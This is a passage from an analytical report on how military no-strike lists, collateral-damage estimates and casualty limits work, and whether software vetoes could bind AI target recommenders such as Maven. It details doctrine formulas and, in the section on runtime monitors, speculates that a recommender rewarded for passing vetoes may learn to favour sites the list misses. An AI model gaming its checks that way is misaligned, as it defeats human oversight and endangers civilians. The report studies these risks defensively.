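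A single installation can belong on both lists. If a naval base has a clinic inside its fence, the base goes on the joint target list and the clinic on the no-strike list, and the two may share an identification number. To tell them apart, analysts must create a separate record for the clinic, with its own outline and category code and, where appropriate, its own suffix to the number. Staff must assume that such a place serves a protected function unless somebody has confirmed otherwise. But they can't apply that assumption to the clinic if analysts have drawn one outline around the whole base and labelled it naval, because the database then has no record of the clinic.

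The same weakness applies to any protected place with a military code. If a school occupies a former barracks that MIDB still codes as a barracks, the search for protected codes does not return the school. Staff who compare the no-strike list with the target list then find no conflict, even if the barracks is on the target list. This is an inference from the published procedure. The Joint Staff knows that wrong codes occur, since it tells DIA to look for them, but comparing the lists cannot reveal this error.

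The effects of other errors can depend on how staff compare the lists. The instruction requires a comparison but does not prescribe a method. Staff could match identification numbers, which is quick and exact, or positions on a map. The table shows what each method should find if somebody proposes a strike on a building that is really a school.

| What MIDB contains | Matching by identification number | Matching by position |
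|---|---|---|
| One record, with the school code and the right position | Conflict found, if the proposed target has the same number | Conflict found |
| Two records with different numbers, one for a school and one for a barracks | No conflict if the proposal uses the barracks number | Conflict found |
| A record with the school code but a position 500 metres away | Conflict found, if the proposed target has the same number | Probably no conflict |
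| One record, with a barracks code | No conflict | No conflict |
| No record | No conflict | No conflict |

A recommender that finds a building in drone footage starts with the building's position but not its identification number. Software can check that position directly against the outlines on the no-strike list, which avoids the problem of duplicate numbers but relies on accurate outlines. If the software instead looks up the building in MIDB and takes the number of the nearest record, it may pick the barracks record. Using both methods and stopping the strike if either finds a match would catch more errors than using one, but would cause more false alarms near military bases. Neither method helps with the last two rows.

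Catching those cases takes information from outside the database. An aid organisation might report the school, and its nomination should then reveal the conflicting code. An analyst might notice children in a courtyard. For the collateral estimate, the Joint Staff wants a trained imagery analyst to judge what a facility is used for, "if time permits". The Joint Staff also makes everyone from intelligence analysts to weapons crews responsible for locating targets accurately and spotting protected places nearby.

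These human checks are the easiest to cut short when software proposes hundreds of targets a day, as in the 2026 war in Iran. A computer can compare even long lists very quickly, but a person needs at least minutes to look at fresh imagery of each building. A command could therefore truthfully report that it had compared every target with the no-strike list while spending less and less time on the only checks that could find a wrong code.

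A recommender might help here if it worked from images alone, without the database label. If its output differed from the label, a person would have reason to look again. Developers would have to keep MIDB's category codes out of both its training data and its inputs.

### NATO and France

NATO makes its lists in much the same way. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the alliance's military headquarters, SHAPE, gives the commander of an operation a no-strike list and criteria for changing it. The commander's staff develop and validate the lists for the operation, and a targeting board maintains them. The lists are based on the NATO Integrated Database, which the doctrine describes as "mainly derived from" MIDB.

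Small allies gain a lot from this arrangement, because few of them could record the facilities of a large country by themselves. But an American coding error can pass into NATO's database. Member states can contribute their own intelligence, which would correct some errors, but there is no reason to expect that for an obscure building.

When NATO operates on a partner country's territory, the partner may also have to supply a list of places not to strike, and the targeting board has to take the partner's views into account. A health ministry should know where its own clinics are, so this list could expose mistakes in the shared database. The doctrine provides for the list only where the host country is cooperating. In an attack on an enemy state, NATO would have to do without that help or rely on whatever the enemy published or passed on through others, even though the enemy's government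 has the best records of its schools and hospitals.

The allies also disagree about which places belong on the list. Under the NATO text, a protected place becomes open to attack only if the enemy uses it for a military purpose and its original function has ended. A hospital that houses a command post but still treats patients therefore keeps its protected status, although NATO classifies it as *dual-use*. The United States entered a formal reservation against this passage. In its view, an object is either a military objective or not, and a working hospital loses its protected status through military use. It objects that an enemy could otherwise shield a headquarters by placing it in a functioning hospital. NATO's rule keeps the hospital off limits when the temptation to attack it is greatest. Under the US position, the patients' protection would depend mainly on the legal rule against excessive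 civilian harm and on the collateral estimate.

This disagreement is a practical problem for a program that enforces the list, because the same hospital, with the same facts recorded about it, could be on the list for a NATO operation and off it for an American one. Software shared by an alliance would need data on whose rule applied to each strike. NATO allows for such differences, since each member can refuse to take part in a particular strike.

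The United States also rejected NATO's rule that, in cases of doubt, commanders should presume an object normally used by civilians is not contributing to military action. It denies that customary law contains any such presumption and argues that the rule might demand more certainty than combat allows. A programmer would need to settle the same question before writing the check, because the software must handle buildings whose use is unknown. Under NATO's presumption, it would treat an apparent school as a school until evidence showed otherwise. The US instruction applies a similar rule only to protected places on military bases.

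The allies differ less in how they train analysts. The Joint Targeting School lists NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands among those whose schools use its course materials, and they may change little apart from the welcome briefing and the lesson numbers. The course takes about 40 hours, including a one-hour lecture on the no-strike process and 12 hours of practical exercises in estimating collateral damage. Analysts who pass have had much more practice estimating what a weapon would do to a nearby school than questioning whether the database identifies the right building as the school.

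France sends its analysts through this course at its national targeting centre in Creil, but it also has its own doctrine. *Estimation des dommages collatéraux* (2014), from the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE), describes the method for estimating collateral damage as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework". That description applies to the estimate of civilian harm, not to the list of protected places. A commander who follows it would reconsider a strike if the estimate were high, but the estimate alone would not forbid the strike.

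## What do collateral-damage rules actually stop?

The American method, like the French one, can refer the decision on a strike to a more senior officer without forbidding the strike. Well before that point, it changes how the attackers carry out the strike, for example by requiring a smaller bomb, a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, or an attack at night.

The Joint Staff reduces the method to five questions that staff must answer before engaging any target:

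1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher command have to decide?

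The process stops altogether only when nobody has positively identified the target or nobody has confirmed it as a valid military target under the rules of engagement. Both checks come before anyone measures a distance.

### Five levels of analysis

Analysts then work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw an area around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the result is "low", the analysis ends, and the strike may go ahead under that level's conditions. If they find any, the result is "high" and they move to the next level, which allows fewer weapons or fewer ways of using them, so the area is usually smaller.

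| Level | What analysts examine | Conditions attached to a low result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The largest area that any conventional US weapon could affect | None, apart from a few listed weapons |
| 2 | Guided weapons as a class | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | One particular warhead, with or without a delay fuse | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, and the chosen fuse setting |
| 4 | One warhead exploding underground or inside the target, and the construction of nearby buildings | That warhead with a delay fuse, with some exceptions |
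| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | The weapon already analysed, and sometimes a time of day |

Unguided bombs and artillery shells skip Level 2, and the Joint Staff strongly discourages their use at Level 4. Some targets need a Level 5 analysis regardless of the distances, including dual-use facilities, which serve both civilians and the enemy's forces.

The conditions can make a strike less effective or more dangerous for the attacker. A bomb that explodes underground may not destroy its target, and a recommended direction of approach may take a pilot over air defences. The Joint Staff therefore describes the method as balancing the risk to civilians against the risks to the mission and to its own troops.

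A low collateral-damage estimate does not rule out casualties. At Levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. If ten people each faced a risk just below that threshold, independently of the others, the probability of at least one serious wound would be about 65 per cent. At Level 4, the threshold is 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings from blast. A slide in the Joint Staff briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) marks casualties as "NO" for Levels 1 to 4 without qualification.

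France uses the same five levels and vocabulary but has no fixed threshold. According to the English edition of its doctrine, CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), the strategic command chooses the acceptable risk for each theatre of operations, for example 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. The same bomb beside the same school could therefore be rated "low" in one campaign and "high" in another.

### Is the school inside the hazard area?

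Analysts search the *collateral hazard area*, which extends one collateral effects radius from the aim point or, for a large target, from the edge of its outline. The radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with an allowance for the weapon missing.

There are two ways to miss. The *delivery error* is the radius of the circle around the aim point in which 90 per cent of the weapons should land. The *target location error* is the radius within which the target's true position lies 90 per cent of the time. The Joint Staff combines them as follows:

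total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Suppose a bomb has a delivery error of 8 metres and the target has a location error of 6 metres. The total error is √(64 + 36) = 10 metres. Adding them would give 14 metres, which is too high because the two errors seldom both reach their worst in the same direction.

Suppose a bomb's fragments are dangerous out to 120 metres and its collateral effects radius is 130 metres. A school whose nearest wall is 90 metres from the aim point is inside the hazard area, so the result is high.

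The planner then considers the same bomb with a delay fuse. The bomb explodes underground, where the soil absorbs most of the fragments, and the main danger is debris thrown out of the crater. If the debris is dangerous out to 60 metres, the radius falls to 70 metres. The school is now outside the radius, and the result is low as long as the crew uses that warhead and fuse setting.

In this invented case the fuse cuts the radius by 60 metres. Better coordinates would cut it very little, since halving the location error to 3 metres reduces the total error only from 10 metres to about 8.5. The formula accounts for errors in the position of the target and the fall of the weapon, but not in the position of the school. If the database places the school 25 metres too far away, the school's wall is actually 65 metres from the aim point and inside the hazard area, even though the strike passed the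 check.

In practice, analysts look up the radius in tables instead of adding up these distances themselves. The military's weapons-effects specialists, who compile the tables, include the total error, generally assume the least accurate guidance system for each guided warhead, and round up.

### Counting casualties

Suppose the school is only 60 metres away. It falls inside the 70-metre radius, so the result at Level 3 is high even with the delay fuse. At Level 4, analysts check whether the blast could damage the building enough to injure the people inside. If the radius for that damage is 65 metres, including the error, the result is high again, and the analysts have to estimate casualties at Level 5.

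The formula for each affected building or outdoor area is:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × casualty factor

The hypothetical school has two floors, each 100 by 60 feet, or 12,000 square feet in total. About a quarter of that, 3,000 square feet, lies inside the 65-metre radius. The command's population table, also hypothetical, lists 20 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.4 at night.

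The *casualty factor* is the share of those people whom the analysts expect to become casualties, and it has only two values. It is 1 for a building that reaches into the inner half of the radius and 0.25 for a building touched only by the outer half. The school is in the outer half, so the estimates are:

- day: 3 × 20 × 0.25 = 15 casualties
- night: 3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3, which the analysts round up to 1

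A playground inside the Level 3 radius would always have a factor of 1, because nothing shields the children from flying debris.

Under the 2015 procedure, the analysts compared these estimates with the casualty cut-off value. If the cut-off was 20, the attack could take place at any hour. If it was 5, the strike was rated low with the restriction "Night attack only". If it was 0, both estimates were too high, and the strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated that authority. Because analysts round up, a cut-off of 0 required this approval even for a caretaker who was probably not there.

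A collateral damage estimate can produce a final result of "high" only at Level 5. A school inside the radius at Level 3 does not stop the strike. Planners either change the strike or continue to the next level, until they have a casualty estimate to present to a commander.

### Where the cut-off value came from

By one account, the limit originated as a way to let commanders fire. Defense Daily interviewed Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed a drone operations cell at the start of the war in Afghanistan. He recalled that on 7 October 2001 an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car. Gersten was sure the four people around Omar were bodyguards, but a military lawyer blocked the shot because they might have been civilians, and Omar drove away.

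A few months later, according to Gersten, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. A commander with a limit of six who counted four people near the target could then fire without further argument from lawyers. This is one officer's recollection, and he thinks the number was a poor substitute for a commander's judgement. But his account fits how the value later worked, when commanders could strike up to a set number and had to ask if they expected to exceed it.

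The civilian casualty limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. A 2017 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times argued that the limits differed between regions for political reasons. It said Afghanistan's limit was zero because civilian casualties damaged relations with its government, while the Pentagon saw the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria as a greater threat.

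Commanders relaxed the limits on civilian casualties in the air war against ISIS during 2016. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported the change in April and linked it to a campaign to retake Ramadi and put pressure on Raqqa, while Defense Daily dates it to the end of the year. The collateral-damage method does not itself produce these limits. Under the 2015 instruction, the President or the Secretary of Defense could set the limit, and a regional commander could do so if neither gave guidance.

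Officers could sometimes get a higher limit easily. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in the war against ISIS, said that he would wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to request a value of 15, and that Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". If so, the limit delayed those strikes only for as long as the call took. We can't tell from his account how many strikes officers changed or dropped to avoid making such a call.

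The limit also could not guarantee how many civilians a strike would kill. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that killed civilians when the coalition's limit was "NCV = 0" (NCV is the military's abbreviation for the cut-off value). The military's report found that the strike had violated the limit. The limit applies to the casualties planners expect, so it can only stop a strike if they know civilians are there.

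### Why the Pentagon dropped it

The Joint Staff removed cut-off values from the 2018 version of its instruction. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the values had been neither effective nor useful.

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who advises the Dutch organisation PAX, partly agrees, because he doesn't trust the estimates behind the rules. He said that he used old census figures when he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, and that in more than 20 years the Pentagon had not checked its predictions against actual deaths. The Pentagon says so many factors affect civilian casualties that isolating the effect of one tool is generally impractical. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research group, strongly disagreed, saying the military needs such statistics to calibrate its tools because predicted and actual harm differ. The Pentagon's argument is a fair reason for not crediting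 the software with lives saved, but it doesn't explain why nobody could compare an estimate of 15 deaths with the number of bodies found. The estimates may be too high as well as too low, in which case recalibration would also spare commanders false alarms, as Defense Daily notes.

Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that civilians fared better when the limit was low, because it sent a clear message from the top. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero goes far beyond what international law requires and can cause civilian deaths by prolonging a war and giving a group like ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

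Some official evidence counts against Woods's view. According to the Cipher Brief, a partly declassified US report on the campaign against ISIS, covering January 2015 to December 2017, found temporary rises in confirmed civilian casualties but concluded that giving lower-ranking commanders more authority to approve strikes was not a major factor. Raising a cut-off value has a similar effect to delegating authority, since it lets the same officer approve more dangerous strikes. But the report's figures are confirmed casualties, and BuzzFeed News had found that the real number was much higher than the government admitted. If the uncounted deaths came mostly from strikes that junior commanders approved, the report would not have detected the effect of delegation.

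### What the estimate leaves out

Some gaps do not depend on calibration, because the Joint Staff deliberately excludes certain dangers from the method:

- *Passers-by.* Analysts don't count people walking down a street or driving past unless they have precise information about them. They are supposed to look for predictable gatherings, such as a football match.
- *Weapon failure.* The estimate assumes that the weapon and its guidance work as designed. It also ignores unknown delivery errors and last-minute changes of tactics by the crew.
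- *Secondary explosions.* Nobody can consistently predict what happens when a bomb sets off an ammunition store or a fuel tank.
- *Most direct-fire weapons.* Tank guns, machine guns, and aircraft cannon and rockets up to 105 millimetres need no estimate, because the danger comes from where the rounds scatter and not from a large warhead. The law of war still applies to them.

The Joint Staff also acknowledges that its tables assume rolling ground and soft soil. On flat, open terrain the effects can reach significantly farther than the published radius. Troops have also seen debris thrown by blast cause significant harm to civilians, but specialists have not worked out how to model it.

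When a target appears suddenly, a forward observer or the aircrew can make a quick verbal estimate of collateral damage instead of waiting for a certified analyst. The Joint Staff calls this a "degraded mode" and usually doesn't allow Level 4 analysis in the field.

Indirect harm is harder to estimate with this method. A strike on a power station can cut power to a hospital many kilometres away, but the casualty formula counts only people inside the weapon's radius. CICDE tells French planners to make a particular effort to estimate such consequences, though its five levels include no calculation for them.

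An American strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how several gaps can coincide. According to the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily, US forces dropped a guided bomb with a delayed fuse on a building to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb also set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

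A lower casualty limit would probably not have helped, because the general did not have the casualty figure to compare with it. The delayed fuse is also one of the method's main ways of protecting neighbours, as in the school example. It contains the explosion within the target building, so it does not protect civilians inside.

### The wrong target

The largest gap is in the question about positive identification, which the method assumes somebody has already answered correctly. In a footnote to that question, the Joint Staff reports that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification".

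The footnote gives no figures and cites only feedback from operations. Its claim may also depend on what commanders count as an incident, because a strike that kills ten civilians after planners predicted ten may attract less attention than one that hits the wrong house. Still, the claim is striking in a document about estimating blast and fragments. If it is right, most incidents start with an error that the rest of the method cannot correct.

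Suppose a target recommender labels an isolated farmhouse where a family lives as a command post, and an analyst accepts the label. The nearest other building is far outside the Level 1 radius, so the collateral-damage estimate is low and any conventional weapon may be used. A more accurate weapon is more likely to kill the family, but the estimate leaves them out because analysts count civilians in the target itself only when they believe it is dual-use or holds human shields.

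The Joint Staff also changed who answers the question. In the 2009 briefing, it was "Can I PID [positively identify] the object I want to affect?" By 2015, analysts had only to ask whether identification had taken place, because, the Joint Staff explained, identification is not primarily the damage analyst's job. This makes sense, since an expert in blast may know little about recognising command posts. But it means the person who studies the surroundings most closely is mainly checking that somebody else has made the identification. Unlike a program that measures distances, an analyst who notices washing on a line can still raise a doubt.

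### What a machine could apply

Software can do all the measuring, and the Pentagon already has tools that automate much of the estimate. A rule that compares a distance with a radius could work as a hard veto, blocking any combination of weapon, fuse and aim point that puts a listed school inside the radius, unless somebody has completed a Level 5 estimate.

A program could also enforce the conditions that a low result depends on, which people in a hurry might forget. If the strike in the school example passed only with a delay fuse, the software could refuse to release a bomb with the wrong fuse setting. If the result allowed only a night attack, the software could block a daytime release. A recommended direction of approach is less suited to automatic enforcement, because the Joint Staff treats it as optional for most weapons and accepts that enemy defences may make it impractical.

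A collateral-damage rule for moving targets has to allow for how far the target can travel between the weapon's release and its explosion. The Joint Staff lets analysts draw the radius around schools and other civilian objects along a vehicle's route instead of around the vehicle, which would give a program fixed zones to avoid. But a car travelling at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres during a weapon's 30-second flight. A strict rule would have to add that distance to the 70-metre radius wherever the driver could turn towards a school, and in a town it might then block nearly every shot.

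The casualty formula is also easy to program, but people choose many of its inputs. If the command's table listed 40 people per 1,000 square feet instead of 20, the daytime estimate for the school would rise from 15 to 30, and a limit of 20 would block the strike instead of allowing it. Analysts may base the Level 4 radius on either the nearest building or the weakest one nearby, and the Joint Staff accepts that the choice can change the estimate. Analysts also decide whether a wall shields a building and whether people at a target are involuntary human shields. The French doctrine excludes from the casualty count volunteers who take a direct part in hostilities by shielding a target, so the count can depend on someone's judgment of their motives.

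Cautious defaults would settle some of these points in advance. The Joint Staff already requires analysts to protect human shields whose status is unknown, and to count every building that isn't clearly uninhabitable. A program could apply those rules consistently and always assume the weakest building and the highest plausible population. It would then block more lawful strikes, and commanders would have to decide beforehand how many blocked strikes they would accept.

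Software can also hold a strike whose expected civilian casualties exceed a fixed number until an officer with the right authority approves it, as the cut-off value required. That officer still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

A program can block a collateral-damage estimate until someone records a positive identification, as the method requires, but it cannot determine from that record whether the person looked at the building or accepted the recommender's label.

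## How can these checks be made binding on an algorithm's recommendation?

Engineers can make a check binding by putting a small, separate program between the recommender and the weapon and giving it a single power, which is to refuse. The recommender may be as large and opaque as its developers like, but its proposals reach the weapon only through the small program, whose rules a person can read in a few minutes. The program would compute something like this:

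permission = recommended AND approved by an officer AND NOT friend AND NOT listed AND NOT over the limit

A badly written veto, added as an "AND NOT" condition, may block lawful strikes, but it cannot authorise a strike that the other conditions forbid, so adding one is much less risky than changing the recommender. This guarantee covers only one recommendation at a time. Over a whole day, an added veto could still lead to other strikes, because blocking one target frees a missile for the next, and officers who know that a program is checking may check less themselves.

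### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech developed an early version of this design, the "ethical governor", with funding from the US Army Research Office. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The MountainRunner blog post *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007) announced his first report that October. His group then built a prototype for a simulated armed drone, and he published a book on the subject in spring 2009.

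The 2007 report covered more than vetoes. Arkin also recommended building ethical limits into the robot's behaviour from the start and giving it "affective functions", or simulated emotions. Hyman, a science writer who interviewed him, links to a demonstration of a robot with guilt. The governor was the part that anyone could bolt onto an existing robot, because it acted only after the control software had proposed to fire. It then worked through these steps:

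1. It compared the robot's certainty about the target with a threshold that people had set before the mission. If the certainty was too low, the robot could not fire, though it could move to get a better look.
2. It turned the sensor and map data into plain statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It tested every active prohibition against those statements. A single violation stopped the attack.
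4. It looked for an order that required force, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If it found none, it did not fire.
5. It searched the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least harm, and refused if even that was too harmful for the target's importance.

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than a set of hard vetoes, because the robot needs a reason to fire even when no veto applies.

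In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The researchers had set the control software to propose an attack on any identified enemy, and it did so. The governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another simulation, an enemy convoy had a hospital to its west, an apartment building to its north and a taxi to its south. The governor rejected release points from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged either building and found one that spared both. It allowed the strike from that point, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

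The second result came from a table that set the acceptable level of collateral damage according to the target's importance. It allowed low damage for a target rated 2 out of 5 and high damage for one rated 5. The researchers called these values purely hypothetical, but with any such table, whoever rates the target can turn a refusal into permission by raising the rating, without changing the rules.

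The prohibition in the cemetery case also depended on the map. It applied when the robot had identified the target and the target was near a cultural landmark. If the cemetery had been missing from the mission data, the governor would not have generated the statement about a landmark, and the prohibition would not have applied. So even a program that refuses to fire without orders can fail to protect an unrecorded cemetery.

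Arkin also wanted the system to message military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. When Hyman asked whether the Pentagon would use the design, Arkin replied that researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback. He later told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" governor for health care.

### Monitors for learned systems

A *runtime monitor* is a program that watches another program and intervenes when that program is about to break a rule. Monitors have become more attractive with machine learning, because nobody can predict everything a neural network will do by reading its code. A monitor can check a recommended building against a no-strike list using only the building's coordinates, without explaining why the recommender chose it.

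A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can observe whether the rule's condition holds. It can check "do not release this bomb within 70 metres of a listed school", but not "do not attack civilians", because somebody has to decide who is a civilian. Developers can give that decision to a second learned model, as in the 2026 checkpoint framework, but then people can no longer read and test the rule.

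Developers also have to decide whether to train the recommender on veto results. If they reward it for proposals that pass, it may learn to avoid listed hospitals, as intended, but it may also learn to favour the kinds of places that the list tends to miss. The number of vetoes would fall in either case, and the command might take the drop as proof that the recommender had improved. No public test of this on a military system has come to light, so it remains a conjecture, but developers could avoid the problem by keeping veto results out of the training data.

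### When the data are missing

A check of the no-strike list can return a match, no match, or no answer. Suppose that the connection to the list fails at random for 50 out of 1,000 recommendations, and that 10 of the 1,000 are protected sites while the rest are lawful targets. If the program allows a strike when it gets no answer, an average of 0.5 protected sites will go through unchecked. Blocking the strike instead would prevent this, but would also hold up an average of 49.5 lawful strikes.

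The block setting therefore delays 99 lawful strikes for each protected site it saves. That ratio depends only on how rare protected sites are among the recommendations, not on how often the connection fails. Whether the delays are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. A strike on a bridge can wait an hour, but a ship's crew with a missile approaching may have less than a minute. This is why a warship's IFF check blocks a shot when it receives a valid friendly reply and lets the crew fire when it receives none.

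The program can also hold the strike and ask an officer, rather than allowing or blocking it automatically. This works if the officer has another way to check the target, such as a recent photograph or a phone call to the office that keeps the no-strike list. If the officer has only the recommender's screen, asking only delays the strike.

None of these settings protects a site that nobody recorded, because a working database returns "no match" for it, which is an answer.

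### Where the rule runs

| Place | What the check can use there | How a strike can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | The latest list, while the staff still have time to change the plan | The scene changes after planning, or someone orders the strike through another system |
| Command post or launcher | The order actually sent, and recent replies from friendly aircraft | One type of launcher lacks the check, or has an older version |
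| Munition | Its own position and course in the last seconds before impact | The list has changed since somebody loaded it, and the munition cannot ask anyone |

A check in planning software is the easiest to keep up to date, but it stops only the strikes planned in that software, and the American armed forces use many such programs. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Army each building their own system on top of Maven or beside it. Each drone maker also ships control software for its own aircraft.

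A check in the munition has the opposite problem. It applies whichever program planned the strike, but its list dates from loading.

Running the check in several places covers some of these gaps, but it doesn't help when a record is wrong, because every copy contains the same mistake.

### Who can switch it off

In Arkin's design, each rule had a marker that showed whether it was active and let operators override it. A short-term store held the rules for a particular mission and changed with the orders. Changing the rules derived from the laws of war required "two-key permission", so no single person could remove them. A no-strike list doesn't fit neatly into either group. The rule against attacking hospitals is permanent, but the list of buildings it covers changes every day, and anyone who can edit the list can lift the veto for one building without a second person's approval.

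Governments may also be wary of letting a supplier control these checks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company could still build a hard veto that the military had ordered and could lift, but it would have trouble keeping one that only its own engineers could remove. Supporters of such limits could object that an armed force able to remove every restraint on its own software is restrained only as long as it wants to be. The White House's answer is that commanders, not suppliers, are accountable for how the forces use AI.

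The same memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A command could satisfy that definition by discovering a bad strike and then correcting the software, whereas a hard veto has to stop the strike before the weapon is released.

### Logging and testing the inputs

An investigator would need a log showing the coordinates that the program checked, the version of the list, the time, the result, and the name of anyone who overrode it. Without the version number, the investigator could not tell whether a hospital was missing from the list or the unit had an old copy.

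Testers can check the comparison by feeding in false recommendations at the addresses of listed hospitals. The program should block every one. This test shows that the program works and is still connected, but it can't reveal which hospitals are missing from the list, because the testers took the addresses from it.

To find protected sites missing from the no-strike list, testers need another source, such as an aid agency's records or a ground survey. If they take 100 sites at random from that source and find 95 on the list, their best estimate is that the list misses 5 per cent. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. The result would also apply only to the area surveyed.

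American oversight of these systems after they enter service looks patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some for identifying targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their system's requirements did not match the department's guidelines. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

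### What present systems block

Air defence has the clearest case of a binding rule. Crews of Aegis ships and Patriot batteries can set rules in advance, often called doctrine, that make the system automatically engage certain tracks, such as anything fast and low heading for the ship. On Aegis, the Mode 5 check blocks the engagement if the track gives a valid friendly reply. Such checks have not prevented every loss, since Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

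For protected places, the public accounts of the no-strike map layer and of Palantir's Collateral Concern Check describe no automatic block.

The same is true of Maven, the most important American target recommender. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal programme with its own place in the budget and, in CSIS's account, effectively the backbone of its effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and can now go from identifying a target to acting on it in one. A veto would be easier to install in one system than in eight or nine. But using one system also means that nobody copies a target from one system to another, a step at which someone might have noticed that it was a clinic.

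Most published figures for Maven's output are counts of strikes, not recommendations. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war in Iran. It is unclear how many of those targets Maven proposed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the software's AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed targets come largely from lists that analysts have compiled over decades.

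Albergotti's sources also say that military lawyers scrutinise the list of those fixed targets, and that reviewers look at each one again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images taken at different times. A target that someone recognised as a school would come off the list, but in this account nothing stops the strike unless a person notices the problem.

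No public source on Maven, the map layers or Palantir's check shows that a no-strike match blocks a strike by itself, though such a block may exist in secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the department's review of autonomous systems.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

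That review comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a new review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the renamed Department of War, still showed the 2023 text in mid-August, but a newer version may have replaced it since.

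The policy section of the 2023 text doesn't mention no-strike lists, friend identification or casualty limits. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing, training and doctrine must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

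This is the closest the policy section comes to a hard veto. A commander could treat the no-strike list as one of the operational constraints, and a weapon about to violate it would then have to stop or ask for human input. But the directive leaves that choice to the commander, and a weapon with wrong data would not detect the violation. The wording has also become weaker in one respect. Paul Scharre, annotating the text for CNAS (2023), another Washington research group, points out that the 2012 version required the department to "ensure" this behaviour, while the new one calls for "sufficient confidence". He adds that the limit on area is new.

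The directive requires that data sources be transparent and auditable to the relevant staff, and that operators have clear procedures for switching functions off. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. This review exempts weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. The second exemption seems to cover Patriot and Aegis.

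The directive may not cover a target recommender at all, because the 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS argues that officials still read the policy as applying to drones and munitions, and that it should also cover software that selects targets and directs weapons. Just Security recommends tighter definitions but no wholesale change, because people already confuse the existing categories.

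CSIS's proposal might not cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it, because the proposed definition still applies only to software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and officers approve Maven's strikes. The software would fall outside the definition even if an officer approved a target every minute with little thought. To bind software that only recommends targets, a rule would have to cover the recommendation itself, for example by requiring a logged check against the no-strike list before any officer could approve it.

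### When the recommender and the list share a mistake

Even a perfectly binding check may do little if the recommender and the no-strike list rely on the same records. Suppose a recommender proposes 1,000 targets, 10 of which are protected sites, and the list misses 5 per cent of protected sites. If their errors are independent, the list catches 9.5 of the 10 on average.

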